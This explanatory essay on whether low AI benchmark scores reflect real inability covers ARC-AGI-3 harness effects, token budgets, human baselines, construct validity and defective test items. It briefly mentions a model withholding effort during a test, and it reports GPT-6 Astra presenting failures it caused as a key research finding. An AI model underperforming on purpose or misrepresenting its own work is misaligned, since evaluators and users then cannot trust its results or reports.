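ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of original puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds AI benchmarks. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and on each turn presses a key or selects a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on earlier ones.

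The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model took to finish it, then:

level score = (h / a)²

A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level scores 25% for it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a model that finishes three levels at human efficiency and then gets stuck scores 40%. If it had taken twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those levels, it would score 10%.

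At launch in March 2026, the four frontier models in the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. Under the formula, a model that finished the first level of four of the 55 test games at human efficiency, and nothing else, would score about 0.5% if each game had five levels. The scores therefore don't mean that the models got 0.1% to 0.5% of the way through the games.

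The limit on actions may have lowered scores more than the paper acknowledges. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The paper calls the effect negligible, since a level finished that slowly would earn at most 4%. But the levels must be played in order, so a model stopped on the first level also loses the chance to earn the other 14/15 of the game's score. This matters if some models are slow to work out the rules but play well afterward.

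The foundation's own tests showed early on that a harness could greatly raise a model's score. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model run Python code to search its record of earlier moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

The paper concludes that models can read the grids well enough, and that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The TR87 result supports the first conclusion but fits less well with the second, because the harness seems to have carried over to TR87, which is not one of the three games the paper says the researchers were targeting.

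### Lost reasoning

ARC Prize at first attributed the low scores to the models' reasoning. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it. They also mistook games for familiar ones such as Tetris, and finished levels without learning anything they could use on the next one.

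OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) gives another explanation for some of these failures. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning that had led to them.

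OpenAI kept the model's reasoning after each move and, instead of dropping old messages, used compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. A model that loses its reasoning after each move could easily finish a level without learning the game, so even evaluators who read the transcripts can mistake an effect of the harness for a weakness of the model.

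The two settings recovered only 25 of the 87 missing points. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports that people have since built harnesses with which the same model scores 100 on the public games. That is weaker evidence about the model, because the harness designers could study those games. The foundation itself has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

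### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers during testing. It used two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only what the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features to preserve private reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

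| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 points |
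| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 points |

The Provider Adapter runs scored higher and cost less at every setting. They also hit a ceiling, since all six scores lie within about three points of each other. The Standard harness leaves far more headroom, but some of that headroom exists because the harness discards the model's own reasoning.

Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. With private reasoning switched off, the model may have done more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may have done that thinking privately and then lost it. A simple way to check this would be to compare the lengths of the visible replies at the two settings.

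Luck is a less likely explanation, although ARC Prize runs each test only once. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one harness ten times on the same 20 games, the scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points. If Astra's runs vary as much, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, and the gap of 17.7 points is about three times that.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one, so the comparison changes both the model and the harness. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%. By this calculation, the newer model accounts for about 55 points of the 92-point gap and the harness for the other 37.

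The newer model accounts for most of the improvement whichever change is counted first, but its exact share depends on the order. OpenAI's settings raised Sol's score on the public games by 25 points. If they raised its score on the semi-private games by as much, Sol would score about 33% there, and the newer model would account for the remaining 67 points.

A change in the prompt's wording may also have helped Astra. The prompt in the launch paper asked for the model's exact action and mentioned that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn. By late September, the Standard harness explicitly invited the model to include any context to carry forward. If ARC Prize made this change between its tests of Sol and Astra, some of the 55 points may be due to the new wording.

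### Which part of the harness mattered

The Provider Adapter differs from the Standard harness in several ways at once. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, took the differences one at a time, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games:

| Old messages | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dropped (Standard) | yes | discarded | 9.2 |
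| summarised | yes | discarded | 63.1 |
| summarised | no | discarded | 36.3 |
| summarised (Provider Adapter) | no | preserved | 71.8 |

Summarising old messages instead of dropping them raised the score by 54 points, although the model still lost its private reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes lowered the score by 27 points, and preserving the reasoning then raised it by 36.

These numbers are rough. Each mean comes from one counted run per game, and two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also changed the limit on summary length partway through and replaced one run as a result. With the original run, the third configuration would average 49.7, and preserving the reasoning would add only 22 points. The published gap between the harnesses was also already large on these four games.

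Lencevicius also ran a more controlled experiment on when lost memory matters. A model saw a fact early in a task and later had to choose it from ten options. With the full history available, an inexpensive OpenAI model was right in all 200 trials. When the harness dropped the early messages, the model was right in 7.5% of trials if it couldn't look the fact up again and in 100% if it could. A small Anthropic model, also without the early messages, scored 0% when it couldn't look the fact up and 100% when it could.

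Before running any large test, builders can judge a harness by whether it lets the model recover what it has forgotten. An agent repairing a program can reopen a forgotten file, but an agent that worked out the rule of a game over 50 moves can't look that rule up again unless it wrote it down.

### What the restriction measures

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that a truly general system should be able to handle a new task through a minimal interface, without special help. The model can keep anything in its notes, and choosing what to keep is part of the challenge. A common interface also makes it easier to compare companies' models, and outsiders can read everything the model carries forward. With the Provider Adapter, even ARC Prize cannot see the preserved reasoning.

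OpenAI replies that the restriction tests the model in a form that nobody uses. Its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its own products preserve that reasoning. OpenAI has a commercial interest in higher scores, but any customer can switch on the two settings, and neither is specific to the games. According to the company blog Noqta, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts such general settings but objects to harnesses made to solve the benchmark.

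Which side is right depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure, and ARC Prize has described that in different ways. An early ARC Prize page lists memory among the abilities tested, and a 2025 ARC Prize post describes memory as how the test taker chooses to store information. On that description, a model that takes poor notes deserves a low score. The 2026 paper instead lists exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. A model that is good at all four can still fail because the harness deletes its plan, and its low score then reflects something other than those abilities.

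The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's argument. ARC Prize says it tries to give people and AI systems the same test procedure, but a person playing these games remembers what they were thinking one move ago. The harness therefore confounded the launch claim that frontier AI lacked a human ability to learn new games. It was less of a problem for the narrower claim that models did badly when they had to rely on their own notes.

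ARC Prize now publishes both scores, clearly labelled, so readers can choose the one that fits their question. Lencevicius's results suggest that a harness could also summarise old messages in the same way for every company's models. This would keep the interface common while removing much of the memory problem.

### Token budgets and attempts

A model may also fail because it runs out of tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the limits for six models on five benchmarks. The team, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also used compaction and let the models submit answers repeatedly. These are the average gains over the upper end of the usual budget:

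| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Increase | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| HLE | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times | 0.3 |

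HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, gives the clearest negative result, because a budget 625 times as large made almost no difference. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weaker evidence that tokens don't matter, because those budgets were already large and were less than doubled. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so each problem is worth 8.3 points, and the gains varied widely between models.

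The gains on HLE and FrontierMath also come partly from extra guesses. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer. On HLE, the gain was 8.3 points when the models got no feedback and 15.5 when they learned whether each submission was right. A user with an unsolved problem usually can't get that feedback.

Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, and on FrontierMath the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than the later ones. A fixed budget that was generous when a benchmark came out can therefore limit later models' scores and hide some of their progress.

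More attempts don't always help. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and concluded that another 100 tries would not solve many more problems, so the number of attempts was not the main limit on its score. Wrong reference answers may have accounted for some of the remaining failures, since Epoch AI hadn't yet corrected the benchmark.

*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested how much a token cutoff had lowered its agents' performance. The agents had a budget of five million tokens, and 21 runs ended because the agents used it up. The researchers repeated all 21 with the same stated budget but without the cutoff. Some agents did much better, but many weak results came from agents that had never run out of tokens, so the cutoff explained only part of the poor performance.

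### The o3 scores on FrontierMath

An older dispute shows how much scores can differ when several conditions change together. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch AI tested the released o3 itself and published a score of about 10% on 18 April 2025. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI had reported 32% with a Python tool, and Epoch AI got 11%.

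The 15-point gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results for o3 is too large to be chance. OpenAI's test had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290, which gives a standard error of about 3.7 points for the difference. To explain the gap, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing during the test, or a different set of problems. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

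Extra computing probably explains much of the o3-mini gap, because the transcripts of OpenAI's high-scoring run were extremely long. Nobody outside OpenAI could say how much, since nobody published a run that changed only the amount of computing. Both o3 scores could be accurate. The higher score was better evidence of what OpenAI could get from its technology at the time, and the lower score was better evidence of what a customer could get.

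### What builders should report

A builder who reports a low score should give scores at several token budgets. One set of long runs can be enough for this. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best result, which let them work out the score at any smaller budget. The method is approximate, because a model that knows it has fewer tokens may work differently. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the builder has measured only a lower limit on what the model can do.

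Builders should also report the share of failures in which the model ran out of budget. Suppose a model solves 30 of 200 items, or 15%, and runs out of tokens on 60 of the other 170. If more tokens can help only on those 60, no budget would raise the score above 45%. The builders rerun the 60 items with ten times the budget, and the model solves 20. It may have solved some of these only because it got a second try, so the builders also rerun the 60 with the original budget, and the model solves four. The larger budget therefore accounts for about 16 items, or eight percentage points.

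Some rules make such failures hard to see. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 of its million tokens. The model can still earn the point, but an unfinished attempt can look like an ordinary wrong answer unless someone counts the forced submissions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts tasks that a model didn't complete as incorrect, which also mixes unfinished attempts with wrong answers. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 of Astra's runs cost more. If ARC Prize had enforced the limit, some of the missing points would have reflected the spending limit.

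Finally, builders should report scores from both a common harness and the best harness they can reasonably build. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model makes comparisons harder and invites tuning to the test. In an experiment by Lehmann and Vahdati, models built their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and revised them twice after seeing results on five games. Scores rose by 8.4 points on those five games but by only 2.8 on 20 others, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Builders should therefore tune the harness on practice items and report its score on different ones.

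Even the best harness gives only a lower limit, because a model may also withhold effort during a test.

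## Checking that the difficulty comes from the intended capability

A benchmark can have correct reference answers, a fair grader and a generous token budget and still be hard for the wrong reason. Many good physicists would do badly on a physics exam written in tiny handwriting. Before treating a low score as a sign of weak physics knowledge, evaluators need evidence that test takers who know physics score well on the exam and that those who lack this knowledge score poorly.

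### Has anyone passed the items?

The simplest evidence comes from having a person with the capability solve the item under the test conditions. One success proves that the item can be done, while a few failures are much weaker evidence that it can't.

The ARC Prize Foundation ran an unusually large check of this kind for the puzzle games in ARC-AGI-3. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants, while its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486. Participants were members of the public who spent 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco. Each received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. It tested 414 candidate games and ended up with 135.

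This rules out impossible games, which is the main purpose of a solvability check. The foundation's summary of the result, "100% solvable by humans", is easy to misread because the selection rule guarantees the 100%, just as HLE's screening rule guaranteed low scores for the models used in it. The rule is also lenient, since a game that only one person in ten can solve would still have two or more solvers among ten players about 26% of the time.

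According to the foundation's records, ordinary players made 342 attempts at the 25 public games and completed the game in 145 of them, or 42%. The public games are intentionally easier than the private ones. All ten players solved the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. Many of those who failed still got far. In bp35, at least eight of the 12 unsuccessful players completed six or more of the nine levels.

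The 42% may be too low an estimate of what people can do. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although players had about 20, so many people seem to have given up early. A reward larger than $5 might have kept them going. But the foundation excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, which probably raised the completion rate.

### Which human a score is compared with

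ARC-AGI-3 scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number a person needs, so they depend on which person the foundation chooses. It originally chose the second-best player on each level, but now uses the median of the players who completed the level.

Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 80 actions, and a model takes 60. The model scores (24/60)², or 16%, under the old baseline and (30/60)², or 25%, under the new one.

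The foundation had good reason to make the change, because on at least one level players had to make a choice before they understood the game, and that choice could lock them out of the shortest solution. A lucky player could then set a baseline that nobody could reliably match by reasoning. The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a poor score on one level no longer rules out a perfect total. It says the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and models.

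When only two or three people complete a level, the new baseline and the old one come from the same person, so the "human baseline" is still one person's play on one afternoon. This is most likely on the last levels of hard games, which also carry the most weight.

The median also leaves out everyone who got stuck. For five of the public games, the foundation lists how far all ten players got. In ft09, four players finished all six levels and two finished none. Even if every player had matched the baseline on each level they completed, the average score on ft09 would have been 46%, because unfinished levels score zero. Across the five games, the same calculation gives an average of 67%. The real average must have been lower, since many players who completed a level were slower than the median.

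A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical visitor to the test centre achieved. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and had effectively reached human parity. If anything, calling this parity understates the result. The launch scores of 0.5% or less were far below ordinary human play on either baseline, although the harness accounted for part of that gap.

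### Experts against non-experts

An item can be solvable and still measure the wrong capability. A crossword in an obscure dialect, for example, may be hard mainly because of the dialect. To check what a test measures, psychologists often use a known-groups test, which compares people who have the intended capability with people who lack it. If the first group doesn't do clearly better, the test is probably measuring something else.

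The best-known example in AI is GPQA, the larger set from which the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond were drawn. In their 2023 paper, David Rein and colleagues gave each question to experts in its field, who had doctorates or were working towards them. They also gave it to highly skilled people from other fields, who could search the web freely and spent over half an hour per question on average. The experts got 65% right, or 74% after excluding clear mistakes they later recognised, while the non-experts got 34%.

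With four options per question, guessing alone gives 25%. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the experts knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%:

(65 − 25) / 75 ≈ 53%, and (34 − 25) / 75 = 12%

The comparison works well because both groups were educated and used to difficult problems, so general intelligence and patience can't easily explain the gap. Web access also helps rule out the possibility that the experts merely remembered facts anyone could look up.

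The best system in the paper, based on GPT-4, scored 39%. A reader in 2023 could reasonably take this as evidence that GPT-4 lacked expert-level ability in these sciences, because there was separate evidence that such ability raised scores. Leading models now answer nearly all of GPQA Diamond correctly, so the questions no longer separate them from experts the way they once did.

Known-groups evidence, such as a gap between expert and non-expert scores, has to come from questions that the builders didn't choose for that gap. Rein and colleagues picked the 198 Diamond questions largely because experts got them right and most non-experts got them wrong, so a large gap on those questions was almost guaranteed. Only the gap on the wider collection counts as evidence.

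The groups also have to differ mainly in the intended capability. Otherwise an item can separate them for the wrong reason, as De Jong's item about German politics did with native speakers and learners. The problem is worse when comparing people with AI models, because they differ in so many ways. If people solve a puzzle and models don't, the cause could be a difference in reasoning, vision, memory between moves or familiarity with computer games.

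### Difficulty of the wrong kind

An item has irrelevant difficulty if test takers fail it because it demands something other than the intended capability. Whether a demand is irrelevant depends on what the benchmark is for. HLE's question about the tendons near a hummingbird's tail requires knowing an obscure anatomical fact. That is fair in a test of academic knowledge but would be irrelevant in a test of reasoning, because a brilliant reasoner who had never read about hummingbird anatomy would fail.

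Even on a test of practical skill, a low score can come from missing knowledge. PostTrainBench, which is supposed to measure progress towards automated AI research, gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small model. According to shash42, the most promising strategy is to train the small model on answers from a stronger one, so the score depends heavily on whether the agent can identify a recent strong model to copy. An agent that is good at research could lose points for picking last year's model. This strategy also can't produce a model better than all existing ones, which automated research would eventually have to do.

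Trick wording is harder to identify, since people can disagree about whether a phrasing is a trick or just careful. HLE's oganesson question is a plausible case. The question specifies 2002 because researchers first made the element that year. A chemist who answers radon may know as much chemistry as one who answers oganesson, but have missed the hint in the date.

People disagree about whether the first ARC test, ARC-AGI-1, measures reasoning or image reading. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Many people treated this as a test of reasoning, but the 2025 paper *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* treats each puzzle as an image to transform. It describes a fairly small vision model, trained from scratch, that solved about 60% of the puzzles without any language model. shash42 cites the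 paper as showing that ARC-AGI-1 "didn't really need reasoning".

That conclusion is a bit too strong. The vision model solved many of the puzzles without step-by-step reasoning in words, so a high score is weaker evidence of reasoning than people had assumed. Its success doesn't show why language models once failed. They received the grids as rows of numbers, and may have had trouble seeing the shapes or finding the rule once they had seen them. To tell these two problems apart, someone has to give a language model the same puzzles with the shapes already described.

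Output format was an issue in *The Illusion of Thinking*, where models had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi. In a comment on the study, critics asked models for a short program that prints the moves instead, and they report that models did very well with 15 disks, a size at which they had failed completely when listing the moves.

Formal proof can be the largest extra demand. FrontierMath Erdős accepts only Lean proofs, although most people care about it as a test of mathematical insight. Epoch AI acknowledges that writing the formal version is almost a separate project. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its prose proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, or 12 million tokens at ten tokens a line, mostly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the prose proof could cite. A model that had the key idea for one of the benchmark's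 68 conjectures would still get no credit without a Lean proof.

### Taking the suspected demand away

The direct test for irrelevant difficulty is to remove the suspected demand, leave the rest of the item alone, and see whether the failures go away:

| Suspected demand | Change to the item | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| an obscure fact | state the fact in the question | the reasoning that uses it |
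| trick wording | rewrite the question plainly | the problem and its answer |
| image reading | replace the image with an accurate description | the reasoning about its content |
| output format | accept any clear answer | the solution |
| formal proof | have mathematicians grade a prose proof | the mathematical argument |

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions about charts, and its builders want to measure reasoning about data. They run a model on the original questions and on a version that gives the same numbers in a table:

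| | Right with the table | Wrong with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the chart | 20 | 5 |
| Wrong with the chart | 50 | 125 |

The score rises from 12.5% to 35%. The model correctly answers 50 questions it had missed and misses five it had answered correctly. Those five losses are probably variation between runs, and some of the 50 gains may be too. The net gain of 45 suggests that chart reading caused about a quarter of the original 175 failures. The low score was therefore partly misleading, but most of the difficulty has other causes. If the builders had guessed the cause correctly, most of the 175 failures should have disappeared.

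The main risk is that the change also removes some of the intended difficulty. If a table lists only the relevant numbers, the model no longer has to work out which numbers matter. The Tower of Hanoi result has the same weakness. Writing a program for the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model can do it from memory, and its success is weak evidence that it could plan the moves itself. People who have the intended capability should therefore check that both versions require the same solution.

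Evaluators can also run the opposite test by keeping the suspected demand and giving the model everything else it needs. For FrontierMath Erdős, they could give a model the prose proof of a conjecture that someone has since solved and ask it only to translate the proof into Lean on a $300 budget. If the model fails, the Lean requirement alone would have been enough to make it fail the original problem, however good its mathematics. If it succeeds easily on a range of such proofs, its earlier failures are more likely to reflect a lack of ideas. For the charts, evaluators could ask the model only to read off a few values.

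It is just as useful to remove the *intended* demand and see whether models still pass. If they do, the test doesn't require the capability it is meant to measure. MMMU Pro consists of questions about images, but shash42 reports that at least half can be answered correctly without the image. A low score on such a test may reflect difficulty with the subject matter as much as with vision. shash42 suggests that builders imagine a model trained to score 90% on their benchmark, then ask what it still couldn't do.

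Builders can avoid some irrelevant difficulty from the start. ARC-AGI-3 excludes letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, geometry, physics and other agents, so they are unlikely to fail for lack of English or cultural knowledge. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels are meant to become harder by combining earlier ideas. These rules did not prevent the memory problem, which came from the harness and could not have been found by looking at the games.

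### Agreement with other tests

A valid test should correlate more strongly with tests of the same capability than with tests of other capabilities. This is hard to check with AI models because almost any two tests correlate across models of different sizes.

Suppose a new biology benchmark correlates at 0.80 with an established biology test and at 0.55 with a coding test, across many models. Both figures look respectable. But suppose each of the three tests also correlates at 0.70 with model size. The correlation that remains after accounting for size is:

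(r − 0.70 × 0.70) / (1 − 0.70²)

This gives 0.61 for the biology test and 0.12 for the coding test, so the new benchmark seems to measure something specific to biology. If its raw correlation with the old biology test had also been only 0.55, there would be little evidence of that, even though the two biology tests would still appear to agree.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows how much model size affects the correlations between task scores. The study used results from 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of task from BBH, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between two kinds of task was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after accounting for size. Kearns then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain the correlations. In a standard version, one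 factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Because this factor rose with model size, Kearns argues that it is a stand-in for size rather than a real general ability.

I'd put less weight on that last step when using this method, because size accounted for only about 47% of the variation in the factor. Larger models might also score better because they have more general ability.

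Kearns's own model treats size as one influence on several separate capabilities and assumes that scores rise along S-shaped curves. Its three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, so no single factor dominated. A version with the same curves but no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The curves, rather than the information about size, therefore seem to have removed the dominant factor.

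Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict scores on a kind of task that the model hadn't seen. The estimates predicted scores better than an existing method on 12 of 19 tasks, but a result at least that good would happen by luck about 18% of the time. The average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single task accounted for about 70% of it. Combining many benchmarks is a sensible way to estimate capabilities, but this study doesn't show that the estimates are valid.

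Leading models' scores differ somewhat by subject. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trails it in software engineering by 164 to 167. Such reversals should be rare if all the benchmarks measured the same general ability. But the gaps are small, and by late October Epoch AI had raised Fable 5.1's overall score to 166, so a revision can be nearly as large as the differences between the models.

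None of this helps much with a benchmark on which nearly every model scores zero.

### Predicting real work

Many people read benchmark scores as a guide to what a model could do in a job, so the most relevant check is often to give the model tasks from that job. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. The two models also had similar scores on the index, so the two measures agreed.

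A month later, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but their scores differed on Epoch AI's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports averages of 82% for Fable and 65% for Astra. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task.

The index evidently misses something that matters for this work, and the October results suggest it may be judgement. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Few benchmarks would catch this mistake, since they usually give the model a finished experiment or a question with a known answer.

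The 17 points are limited evidence on their own. With only about 11 tasks, scoring 0% instead of 80% on one task lowers a model's average by seven points. The average also depends on which tasks are included. Epoch AI had dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. If that task had stayed in as a twelfth with a score of 100%, Fable 5.1's average would have been about 68%.

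GDPx, another test of professional work with 206 tasks in 11 fields, puts the same two models in a different order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra comes first, despite weak results in software engineering. Both findings can be right, because a research group's daily work involves a different mix of tasks from chip design, law and finance. A builder who claims that a benchmark predicts "real work" should therefore specify the kind of work.

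A benchmark can also predict how models will rank on other tasks without predicting how many of those tasks they can do. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, and people judge whether the AI's result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had also led GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath's hardest problems, so the order is the same. But Fable 5's 92.6% on GPQA Diamond would have been far too high an estimate of the share of freelance projects it could complete.

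### When people are a poor guide to models

The main objection to human baselines is that people and models find different things hard. A person can see at a glance that a chart is cluttered, but Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart for Epoch AI despite having many examples of the house style. The same family of models answers science questions that educated people get wrong even with web access. People who do well on difficult exams often have practical skill too, but that correlation may not hold for a system that learned in a completely different way. For this reason, Kearns warns against applying theories of human ability to models unchanged.

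The objection doesn't affect solvability, because an item that a person has solved has a solution, whatever the person found easy or hard about it. It also doesn't affect claims that are explicitly about people, such as the claim that models need more actions than people do to learn a new game, because human performance is by definition the right standard for those claims.

GPQA's results show that expertise raises people's scores, but a model could reach the same answers in another way. This is a stronger objection to known-groups evidence, and evaluators can answer it by running the known-groups test on models. They could take two copies of one model, train one further on chemistry and the other on law for the same length of time, and give both a new chemistry benchmark. The copies would be nearly the same in size and general ability, so if the chemistry-trained copy scored clearly higher,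 that would be good evidence that knowledge of chemistry raises the score. If both copies gained equally, the benchmark would probably be measuring something more general, such as skill at taking tests.

Evaluators can also measure how far human and model difficulty differ on each item. In ARC-AGI-3, 6 of 12 players solved TR87, while only 2 of 14 solved BP35. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on a variant of TR87 and failed BP35, so the game that was harder for people was also harder for the model. Without the harness it failed both, and evaluators could not have told why from the human results. Two games are too few to establish a pattern, but the same comparison across a whole benchmark would show which items are easy for people and impossible for models. Those are the first items to check for demands unrelated to the intended capability.

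## What later and stronger models reveal about an old low score

Evaluators can run the checks described so far as soon as a benchmark comes out, but better models later give them another way to tell whether difficulty or defects caused a low score. If early models failed because the items were hard, stronger models should solve them, roughly in order of difficulty, and scores should rise in step with scores on related tests. If defects caused the failures, scores should stop rising well short of 100%, and most of the items that the best models still miss should turn out to be faulty.

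### The attainable maximum

Suppose a share f of a benchmark's items are defective, and models get credit on those items at a rate m anyway. A model that answers every sound item correctly then scores:

attainable maximum = 1 − f + fm

For a benchmark of 500 items with f = 20% and m = 10%, the maximum is 82%. Four generations of models might do as follows:

| Success on sound items | Score on the whole test | Share of failures that fall on defective items |
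|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 31% |
| 80% | 66% | 53% |
| 95% | 78% | 82% |
| 99% | 81% | 96% |

Between the last two generations, failures on sound items drop from 20 to 4, but the score rises by only three points. A reader who takes 100% as the maximum would see progress nearly stop around 80%, and might conclude that the models lack something the last fifth of the items require. This mistake was easy to make with SWE-bench Verified, whose best score had stalled near 81% when OpenAI's audit found faults in at least 16% of the tasks.

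A high score limits how many harmful defects a test can contain. GPT-6 Astra missed about eight of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, so at most eight can have a fault that cost it a point. This limit is only as reliable as the score, because a model that has memorised wrong reference answers would gain points on faulty questions, which would hide the faults.

### What cleaning did to old benchmarks

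*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) investigated the errors that remain when benchmark scores plateau below 100%. Leading models were scoring about 95% on GSM8K, and many people attributed the remaining errors to label noise. The team sampled questions from 15 older benchmarks, using every question when a benchmark was small, and gave them to several frontier models. They then read every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected wrong reference answers, and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. For example, one GSM8K problem starts with ten stalls of cows but later divides more cows among twenty stalls.

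The table shows the average number of errors per model before and after the cleaning. The last two columns are calculated from the drop in errors.

| Benchmark | Faulty questions | Errors before | Errors after | Implied m | Implied maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 27 of 300 | 10.1 | 5.2 | 82% | 98.4% |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 30 of 300 | 18.8 | 4.3 | 52% | 95.2% |
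| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 5 of 200 | 16.6 | 15.0 | 68% | 99.2% |

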